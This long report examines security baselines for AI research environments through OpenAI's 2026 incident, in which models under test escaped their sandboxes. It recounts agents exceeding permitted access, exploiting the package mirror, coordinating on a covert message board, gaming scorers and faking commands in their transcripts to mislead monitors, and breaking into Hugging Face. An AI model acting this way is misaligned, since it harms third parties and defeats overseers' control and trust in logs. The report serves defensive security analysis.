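# Security baselines for AI research environments against capable adversaries

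## What an AI research environment contains and who might attack it

An AI research environment is the set of computers, networks, shared services and storage in which a developer trains, tests and keeps AI models before releasing them. Unlike the systems that serve a finished product to customers, it holds models that nobody outside the company has used, often runs them without the filters that a public version carries, and is constantly reconfigured by researchers. For years the main worry was that a rival, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might steal a valuable model. But in July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

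Competent companies secure their IT by patching software, checking identities and watching logs. It is unclear whether these measures protect a research environment against a *capable adversary*, an attacker with the skill of a frontier AI system (one of the most advanced of its time). The attacker may be a person using the system from outside or the model that the researchers are testing.

### Inside one environment

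OpenAI published descriptions of its research environment in June 2024 and again after the 2026 breach. At the centre of the environment is a cluster of accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Training jobs on the cluster adjust a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, and now and then save a copy of them, called a *checkpoint*, to storage. A scheduler decides which job runs on which machines. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes using Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, for this on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A separate key-management service stores the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity. Researchers connect from their laptops over an encrypted link.

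Laptops deserve more attention than they usually get. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, remarked that some researchers at AI companies still had weights on their own machines. A company's protections for its checkpoint storage don't cover those copies.

The environment also contains the code that models run. Current models work as *agents*, through a surrounding program, the harness, that lets them type commands, open files and use a browser. Developers confine those commands to a *sandbox*, which should keep the model's code away from the host machine and the network. Sandboxes are commonly built as containers or virtual machines. A *container* is an isolated process environment that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Containers use few resources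 and start quickly, but a flaw in the shared kernel can give an intruder control of the host, whereas an intruder in a virtual machine must also break through the software that simulates the computer.

A test run on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find a software flaw and build a working attack on it, shows how the parts fit together. A researcher submits the job and names a checkpoint. The scheduler finds free machines, loads the weights onto accelerators and starts a fresh container for each attempt. The model reads its task and writes a command, the harness passes the command to the container and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This loop can continue for hours. In the usual arrangement, the weights stay outside the container, which receives only the model's commands.

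Suppose the model now needs a software library. The container is not allowed to send *egress*, or outbound traffic, to the public internet, so it requests the library from a *package mirror*, an internal store that holds copies of public software and fetches what it lacks. In its technical report on the breach (August 2026), OpenAI identifies its mirror as JFrog's Artifactory. Some workloads could also reach a web cache, which passed on internet pages under central controls. When the model finishes, a scoring program checks the answer and the environment logs the result.

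The mirror is a *shared service* that many isolated containers can reach and that can itself reach the internet. A container with no internet connection could therefore have an *indirect route* out, meaning a path through a connected machine. OpenAI knew it was making a trade-off, since some tasks need packages or browsing, and it set the rules for each workload according to the threat as it then understood it.

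### What there is to lose

Security people discuss weights more than any other asset, for economic reasons. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argued that weights concentrate everything expensive about a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief can perhaps infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also train away the safety behaviour that the developer put in. Frontier weights run to terabytes, however, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, which helps the defender.

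Algorithmic know-how is far more compact than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, and notes that someone could learn some of the most valuable ideas by overhearing a phone call. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only once someone with chips, data and engineers applies it. It can then improve every model they build.

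RAND's two studies deal with confidentiality. A research environment has at least two other things to protect, and the events of 2026 concerned these more than confidentiality.

One thing to protect is the integrity of the tests. A developer tests a model before release to learn what it can do and which safeguards it needs. If the model obtains the answers some other way, the score no longer measures the skill, and the developer may base its safeguards on a false result. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, agents in the ExploitGym runs developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. A person could corrupt results too. Thiergart also lists sabotage of training data, or of the model itself, as a danger, and notes that subtle damage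 could go unnoticed for a long time.

A research environment also contains computing power, cloud accounts, credentials and network connections that an attacker could use to harm third parties. OpenAI states that the July breach did not affect its customers' data or its products, but Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests, lost credentials and private code. Developers who count only their own losses when planning security would rate that breach as minor.

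### Two capable adversaries

The outsider is the more familiar attacker. A criminal group or an intelligence service uses AI systems to look for flaws, write attack code and try many ways in at once. By May 2025 Thiergart could cite a case in which somebody had used o3, an OpenAI model of that year, to find a *zero-day* in the Linux kernel. A zero-day is a software flaw that the people who could fix it don't know about when an attacker first uses it. After the breach, OpenAI warned other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction or moves one step at a time. The outsider still has to get past login pages, firewalls and phishing filters to reach the cluster, and most of what companies spend on security goes to strengthening these defences.

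The model under test starts inside the environment, where the developer has given it a computer and a task. It also holds valid credentials because it needs them for its work. OpenAI, for example, had given many workloads the same login for the package mirror so that they could install software. Agents used that login to leave each other messages on the mirror, without exploiting any vulnerability. An access-control system that checks only whether a credential is genuine would not have flagged this.

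Testing a model for dangerous skills also requires the developer to switch safeguards off. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that block risky cyber work in its products, since a filtered model would not show its full ability. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold once it restored the harness and standing instructions of its public product. The research environment may therefore have to contain a version of the model that is more likely to attack its surroundings than any version released to the public.

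A developer can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for. Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. That is the total for the week, not the number active at one time, but it is far more than any programme against disloyal employees has had to plan for. Once one copy posted a discovery on the board, the others could read it.

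A model counts as an adversary here because of what it can do to the environment, whether or not it is malicious. According to The Stack, Abhishek Bhardwaj, who works on sandboxes at OpenAI, told a 2026 conference that attacks from inside a sandbox can be intentional or unintentional. He said models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by seeking full control of a machine. OpenAI likewise attributes the July breach to models trying to solve their assigned tasks. The motive changes little about sandbox design, since malicious and overeager programs can escape through the same flaw.

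Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a possible attack that combines the two adversaries, in which an outsider poisons training data so that a model, once inside, leaks secrets when a trigger appears. They report growing concern about this among security staff at frontier companies, but present it as an emerging risk, not something that has already happened.

### What counts as ordinary hardening

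Here, ordinary hardening means six practices. Patching installs vendors' fixes for known flaws. Strong authentication requires more than a password, typically a hardware key or a code. Least privilege gives each person, program or model only the access its task requires. Segmentation divides the network so that a break-in in one part does not open the others. Logging records who did what, and incident response provides the people and procedures to act on those records. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for organisations that build AI systems, covers similar practices and adds encryption, staff training and stores of vetted software packages.

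These practices counter the usual steps of a break-in. After getting a foothold, an intruder tries *privilege escalation*, gaining more rights on a system than anyone granted, and *lateral movement*, going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. Least privilege and segmentation make both harder. Neglecting the basics is still a common cause of breaches. RAND traces the breach of LastPass, a password manager, to a flaw on an employee's home computer for which a patch had existed for more than two years. Patching doesn't help against a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. A vetted package store keeps bad software from coming in, but agents may still be able to get out through the store, which became their main route at OpenAI.

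OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research environment is a good example of ordinary security practices applied carefully. Kubernetes policies restricted what each workload could do. The environment blocked outbound traffic by default, except to a short list of permitted destinations. Access to sensitive resources expired unless staff renewed it, and access to stored model weights needed approval from several people. The company had hired an outside firm to attack the environment and had its own team for the same purpose. For some higher-risk tasks, it ran code in gVisor, a container system with additional isolation. A few of these measures, especially multi-party approval, went beyond ordinary practice.

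The account lists the dangers as theft of weights and secrets, unauthorised access by staff and hijacked employee accounts. It describes AI models as property to protect and, in one place, as an assistant, with GPT-4 suggesting suitable access roles to employees. OpenAI expected the practices of the time to fall short eventually. A month earlier, its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had proposed six measures to complement existing controls. OpenAI now applies stricter standards to its research environments and says that meeting them has been very costly and has delayed its research.

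### RAND's five attackers and five levels

Most discussions of AI security use RAND's framework to describe how much protection is enough. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers in the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has every protection from SL1 and SL2.

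| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Example | Matching level, with one of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: multifactor login |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: weights only on servers, never on local devices |
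| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3: staff reach weights only through an interface that hinders copying |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A routine operation by a leading state-sponsored group | SL4: hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
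| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable. A cross-industry task force that Thiergart co-leads has been working to make it an option. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. Her remark about laptops is consistent with this estimate, since keeping weights on a laptop fails SL2.

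RAND drew up the scale in 2024 for human organisations, and it fits AI attackers badly. Its classes assume that skill and labour cost money, so that $10,000 buys one professional for a few weeks. If outside attackers use AI agents for labour, a small group may be able to attempt what once took a large one, and defenders can no longer infer the group's class from its budget. RAND noted that its feasibility scores described the present and might change substantially.

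The model under test is hard to place in RAND's classes, because each class of attacker can do everything the class below it can. A model in a sandbox cannot bribe a guard or stage an armed break-in, as an OC4 operation might, yet models at OpenAI found and used several zero-days. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because it assumes their access makes up for having far less skill and money than the criminal groups in that class, but a frontier model has both access and skill.

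Ordinary hardening corresponds closely to SL1 and SL2. RAND describes SL2 as mainly the fundamentals and current best practice, applied everywhere, and says its threat model excludes insiders. Protection against insiders begins at SL3, and much of what RAND lists there, such as security training and reducing the number of people with access to the weights, presupposes that the insider is an employee. A developer could therefore complete every item in SL2 and still have no defenses designed for an attacker that starts inside the developer's own cluster.

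## How ordinary security measures failed inside OpenAI's research environment

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's research environment had most of the protections that a competent company would install. OpenAI blocked internet connections, gave each run its own sandbox, and kept people on call to answer alerts from a monitoring tool. Over about ten weeks, its own models got past all of this. Some protections failed because the models found previously unknown software flaws. Others were missing, and in a few cases a protection produced a warning that nobody acted on. The difference matters to other developers because they can add missing controls but cannot be sure that their software has no unknown flaws.

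Nearly all the public evidence about how the controls failed comes from OpenAI, which ran them. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Three outside investigators also spent six days at OpenAI in July and August: two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, but Greenblatt says their scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards or response worked.

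### Notes in the package mirror

The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to the package mirror on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet connection, so it could not do the task as written. OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the documents, an attack known as *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker who can't reach a destination gets a server that can reach it to send the request. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror.

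Four days later another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It wrote a note to the mirror asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. From 13 May other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the mirror gradually became what OpenAI calls a message board. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but workloads with the shared login could read what the others had written. As Greenblatt understands it, the mirror's software isn't designed to isolate users from one another.

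On 26 May an agent succeeded in using request forgery to make the mirror contact the open internet on its behalf, relying partly on information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used the web cache, through which OpenAI let them read internet pages. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had publicly exposed, created a repository with them, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face that passed on further requests. OpenAI describes no flaw in the cache, which evidently forwarded requests that wrote data to outside sites as well as requests that read from them.

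At the time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. But OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July incident still did not know that the board existed.

OpenAI kept training models with the hole it had left open in May. According to a timeline that Simon Willison, a software developer, drew up from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. The model had access to the mirror and to the messages that earlier models had left there, and it later drove most of the July activity. OpenAI's retrospective review found that agents probed the infrastructure around them increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced this model, and that some of them earned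 reward for tasks they had completed that way.

### Administrator access and an alert that changed nothing

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, the test of attack-building skill, turned the ordinary shared login into administrator access to the mirror. They used a previously unknown flaw in an old function for renewing credentials, which did not properly check its input. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning as "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" Within 22 minutes, agents had created two administrator accounts of their own. By 29 June, they were running their own commands on the mirror through scripts they had installed as extensions.

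OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about a day after the agents had gained these rights. It had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to see which services answer. The staff on call investigated and correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route into the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

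OpenAI has not explained this decision. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym requires models to attack software, so attack traffic from an ExploitGym run can look like the test working as intended. OpenAI would surely have responded differently to an alert about the same sweep from an accountant's laptop.

### The outage, the repair and the second escape

Late on 4 July the mirror stopped working under the volume of agent activity. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found the unauthorised account, the installed scripts and changes to the mirror's configuration. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had brought a rebuilt mirror online, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. As a side effect,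 the rebuild wiped the message board. According to Axios, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

Responders rebuilt the compromised mirror server, but it still sat between the sandboxes and the internet, and the same models went back to work beside it. The repair seemed to hold at first, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents used another unknown flaw in it to get out again and opened a public bug tracker for an open-source project.

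By that afternoon the agents also had a new message board. OpenAI had removed the shared login, so they wrote their messages as folder names on the mirror, which let them create folders without logging in.

METR's investigation is the main source for the scale of what followed. Greenblatt reports that the ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents, some running the persistent research model and others GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. More than 50 agents found the main board within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, its roughly 1,200 users had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents never appeared on the board, but with tens of thousands launched, a barrier that stops all but one in a thousand still lets dozens through.

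On 9 July an agent obtained root access (full control) on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same that night. It then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so it reached the internet through the mirror instead.

Another workload spent that day targeting the supply of test software. It used another previously unknown flaw to make the mirror store the agent's own content under the name of a trusted container image, the template for new containers. Any test that later requested the trusted image could have run the agent's code instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

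Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. On 13 July they also exploited unsafe handling of package data to run code on OpenAI's mirror again, and stole the key the mirror uses to sign administrator credentials. Anyone with this key can create valid credentials without a password. OpenAI's next response began six days later.

### Cluster control on 19 July

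The alert that finally led to a full investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The monitoring tool had detected unusual calls to identity systems, made using the mirror's roles. Most of the damage inside OpenAI's own network happened after this alert and before anyone stopped the tests.

OpenAI's log for that afternoon shows agents using stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 secrets from the company's secrets-management service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included sensor credentials for the monitoring tool. Just before 16:00, agents took full control of a machine underneath the mirror by exploiting a flaw in its Linux kernel. The flaw was public, and the agents fetched and adapted an existing exploit.

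In a separate run on the same day, a different unreleased model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror's cache readable without logging in. It produced a new administrator credential, which the mirror accepted. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual-machine environments. They also created load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet inward, and may have exposed some internal systems as a result.

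Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Early on 20 July they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Later that day they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. On 16 July Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in, and the next day OpenAI had written to it as a customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. After finding the credentials, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably the attackers.

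### Which controls failed, and how

Some of OpenAI's controls were absent or weak, some produced warnings that nobody acted on, and some failed because an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw.

| Control | What happened to it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Block on direct internet access | Refused a direct connection on 9 July; agents went round it through the mirror | Unknown flaws, in the mirror |
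| Web cache | Forwarded requests that wrote data to outside sites (26 May) | Absent or weak |
| Separation of users on the mirror | Workloads could read each other's messages, in May and again in July | Absent or weak |
| Access checks on the mirror | Agents gained administrator rights on 26 June and 13 July | Unknown flaws |
| Sandbox around each run | Two agents took over the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes (9 July) | Unclear; OpenAI has named no flaw |
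| Patching of the mirror | OpenAI closed the June flaw by 6 July; agents used others from 8 July | Unknown flaws |
| Patching of the Linux kernel | A public flaw was still open on 19 July | Absent or weak |
| Credentials | Many workloads shared one login; key material lay readable in the cache; stolen credentials opened 956 secrets | Absent or weak |
| Alerts from the monitoring tool | Flagged the port sweep on 27 June | Present, but nobody acted |
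| Automated review of the models' reasoning | Did not run on these tests | Absent or weak |
| Incident response | Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and diagnosed the June run, then let work continue | Present, but nobody acted |

Some of these entries are debatable. The kernel flaw was recent, and OpenAI does not say how long a fix had been available, so the delay in patching may have been days, which is common in large companies, or much longer. Incident response was partly missing, not just unused. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs, and has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. On 27 June the on-call staff apparently had to decide without those rules.

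Agents learned to make a command appear in their transcripts while a different one ran. Greenblatt found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it small-scale as far as the investigators could see. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both statements can be true if the investigators' transcripts and the monitors' logs are different records. A defender who relies on transcripts to reconstruct an attack would want to know whether they are, but confirming OpenAI's claims was outside the investigators' scope. OpenAI had commented on drafts of the investigators' report, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

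### Would basic hygiene have been enough?

Security professionals use *hygiene* to mean ordinary security practices done consistently. Several outside commentators think hygiene would have prevented the July breach. Three facts support this view: many workloads shared a credential, a machine ran a kernel with a publicly known flaw, and staff dismissed an alert. IANS, a security research firm, collects the views of practitioners who advise it in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). One of them, Jake Williams, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the mirror and still did not add monitoring that would catch the next attempt.

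In May and June, the shared credential let agents post on the first message board and was the starting point for their administrator access. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) draws the same lesson, that agents can turn even a leftover upload credential into a shared memory. OpenAI removed the credential on 5 and 6 July, but even with the known flaw also closed, the barrier held for less than two days. Agents were on the internet and on a new message board by 8 July.

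The agents that escaped in July came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and the earlier route to the internet were open. A model without that history might have taken longer to escape, or might not have looked for a way out. Fixing the credential in April might therefore have done more than fixing it in July, but nobody can now measure how much more.

The kernel flaw is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents used it on 19 July, six days after the last serious activity at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to that breach. Patching the kernel would have closed one of the agents' routes into OpenAI's cluster, but it would not have protected Hugging Face or stopped the other model from rebuilding its administrator access with leftover key material the same day.

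When the dismissed alert came, the agents had held administrator rights for about a day. A proper investigation would probably have found what the responders found on 5 July, eight days earlier. Nobody needed to know about the flaw to act on the alert, because a person can halt a run without understanding how the agents got in. The same is true of the internal team's observation in late May, about six weeks before the agents started on Hugging Face.

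The other reading is that ordinary security measures, however thorough, are not enough once models can find new flaws themselves. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that speakers at the August session called the episode a "watershed moment" and urged organisations to invest in autonomous defences. Considerable evidence supports this view. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding nine previously unknown flaws in self-hosted copies of its product. OpenAI also says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

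JFrog recommends faster patching. It points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after what JFrog calls the first security event, and it describes that speed as the new standard. The events of July weaken this argument, because agents then escaped from the patched system in about the same time. Fast patching helps against an attacker who has one flaw and needs months to find the next. It helps much less when many agents search in parallel, using compute that JFrog, citing OpenAI's reconstruction, puts at 3 million GPU hours for the whole chain of events.

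JFrog, which sold the product containing the flaws, and OpenAI both have an interest in stressing how new the flaws were. OpenAI's first public statement, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered on 21 July, attributed the escape to a zero-day in third-party software. Each later disclosure made the new flaws look like a smaller part of the explanation. SC Media (2026) reported that the company did not reveal until Black Hat that a similar internal incident had come days before. The May observation and the June alert became public with the technical report three weeks after the conference.

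The capability reading also leaves out what a new flaw can achieve by itself. Request forgery gives an attacker whatever network access the tricked server has. OpenAI says its mirror had internet access for the limited purpose of downloading packages, but agents used it to open a bug tracker and later to relay requests to arbitrary sites. A firewall that let the mirror connect only to package sites would have blocked much of this, whichever flaw the agents found. This is ordinary segmentation of the kind OpenAI described for its environment in 2024. It might not have stopped everything, because agents could have stored data on a permitted package site, and they did use a public store of that general kind as a staging area.

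Better preventive hygiene would probably have delayed the agents and reduced what they could reach, but the events after 6 July suggest that it would not have contained them. The hygiene explanation is right about detection and response. OpenAI had three chances to act on what its staff had seen, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and a firm response to any of them would plausibly have spared Hugging Face.

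This conclusion depends on the attackers having been noisy. They swept the network and overloaded a server. They tried to doctor transcripts to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A model that hid its activity from staff would have set off fewer alerts, and better escalation rules help only when there is an alert to escalate. Even though they were noisy and responders were at work, the agents made considerable progress in the five and a half hours after the 19 July alert.

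### OpenAI's conclusion and its omissions

OpenAI takes a position between the two readings. It writes that fundamentals such as least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever", and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several independent controls for each security objective, so that agents must defeat all of them. It also warns that secure settings decay, because a few unrelated changes over several days can open an unintended gap. It proposes having its own models continually test whether the most important guarantees still hold.

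OpenAI had many controls in July, but a surprising number were not independent of each other because they relied on the mirror, the approved source of software. Agents used the mirror to reach the internet, communicate, store stolen keys and finally get into the cluster. The block on direct connections was sound by itself, but it lost most of its value because a weaker system next to it could reach the same destinations. Monitoring was not fully independent either, once agents could read the credentials of the monitoring tool's sensors, though OpenAI reports no sign that they used those credentials to blind the tool.

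Outside analysts were less satisfied with what the company published. Jessica Hebenstreit, another practitioner quoted by IANS, complains that OpenAI tells defenders to learn from the incident without describing what they should do, and that it passed up the chance to set up and fund a public working group on new controls. IANS itself recommends, among other things, comparing logs across agent runs, since sharing credentials or probing the same service repeatedly may look suspicious only when someone views the runs together. The message board is a good example, because one agent's log shows odd requests to a package mirror, and a reviewer would need to read many logs to see that the agents were conversing.

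Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's technical report omits the agents' prompt and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's account includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. She also notes that the report lacks the examples of agents' early messages that OpenAI showed at Black Hat. OpenAI's accompanying post does quote a number of messages, mostly from July, so this gap is narrower than the others. The missing prompt matters more for judging the controls, because it would show whether OpenAI told agents to stay inside their sandbox and they disobeyed, or whether it left out this simple control.

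OpenAI's account is also still changing. In September, its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said that the company had first seen the episode mainly as a security problem but now saw it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI still described the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind it had identified. In October, the Vietnamese newspaper report *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, published by SGGP, said that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on its agents' actions and had notified more than 100 organisations, though a notification did not necessarily mean that agents had broken in. OpenAI expects the review to take months.

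## What AI attackers achieve in test networks and in real ones

OpenAI's agents attacked a network in which they already had a machine and a login, and they soon had notes from earlier agents. Few attackers start with these advantages, so this case is a poor guide to how AI attackers perform elsewhere. Other evidence comes from research on a *cyber range*, a network built to measure attack skill, and from real break-ins. There have been few such break-ins, and the one at Hugging Face is the best documented.

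### Measuring skill on a cyber range

The simplest test of hacking skill is a Capture the Flag challenge, in which a model attacks one deliberately flawed program and returns a secret string to prove that it got in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that no model could solve its expert-level challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that AISI tested in the spring of 2026, solved 73 percent of them.

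These challenges test one skill at a time. UK AISI moved on from them because they were too simple, lacked realism and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). An intruder in a real company has to chain dozens of steps across several machines, keep track of which password works where, and back out of dead ends.

The designers of a range connect machines running various operating systems into a realistic network and plant weaknesses along at least one route from the attacker's first machine to the final goal. They divide the route into steps and count how many the model completes, so a model that stalls halfway still gets a partial score. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with a 32-step route, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though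 *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester* (Bowley, 2026) gives the estimate as 14.

Completing a chain of 32 steps requires high reliability at each one. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that passed each one 90 percent of the time would complete the whole chain only about 3 percent of the time. To complete three runs in ten, it would have to pass each step about 96 percent of the time.

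Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished two runs in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts per model are too few to tell from a one-run difference which model is better. At that time no model had finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

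Bowley, who is sceptical of the excitement about Mythos, considers the range one of AISI's more significant results, but notes that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, came close to finishing it in its best run. A narrow lead can still matter a great deal, because a small gain in reliability at each step makes a model much more likely to complete the whole attack. Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 96 percent multiplies the share of complete takeovers by about eight.

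AISI wrote in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had beaten its earlier trend. In July it found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's filters, so this gap roughly measures how long defenders have before outsiders get a skill that a leading company's model has shown in a test network.

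However, a model's completion rate also depends on how it is tested. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears. It also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model finished a run as well as whether it did.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI concluded from the Mythos result that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. According to AISI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the test ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and do not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

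AISI intends to build ranges with real-time incident response and endpoint detection (software on each machine that watches for signs of an attack). Ghanem had already described defensive tools as part of the institute's designs in February 2025. By late October 2026, AISI's blog still listed no result from a range with active defenders, so the completion rates above come from networks without them.

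Of these omissions, the missing penalty probably distorts the results most. If each action has a small chance *p* of getting the attacker to the goal and a small chance *d* of making the defenders throw the attacker out, the attacker succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + *d*). On a range without defenders, *d* is zero, so an attacker with enough budget eventually reaches the goal if a route exists. If *d* equals *p*, the attacker succeeds half the time. If *d* is ten times *p*, the attacker succeeds in about one campaign in eleven. A range that reports only completions doesn't measure *d*.

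Decoys would raise *d*. They are fake accounts, credentials or servers that employees have no reason to touch, so any use of them strongly suggests an intruder. Real networks also carry the traffic of people at work, which can hide an attack and produces false alarms that tire defenders. The designer of a range knows every machine on it and has made sure that the goal can be reached. Real networks contain undocumented machines, and they may have no route to the goal or many that their owners have never noticed.

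### Four days in July

Hugging Face lets people upload datasets, and its servers open the uploads so that visitors can view and search them. The company's software therefore routinely processes files from strangers. The intruders came in through this data-processing pipeline, which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, calls the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

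Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company's investigators had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. A detailed reading of that account by the IT firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives the number of actions for each day.

| Day | Actions | What the agents mainly did |
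|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Left OpenAI's network and set up a base outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looked for information and credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Ran code at Hugging Face and spread through its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Explored the internal network and reached source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copied data out, tried to keep their access, tidied up |

The outside base was an application for running test code, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the internet without requiring a login. An agent took full control of the customer's container and ran much of the campaign from there. OpenAI says that on 10 July another agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The agent checked that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials on the agents' message board.

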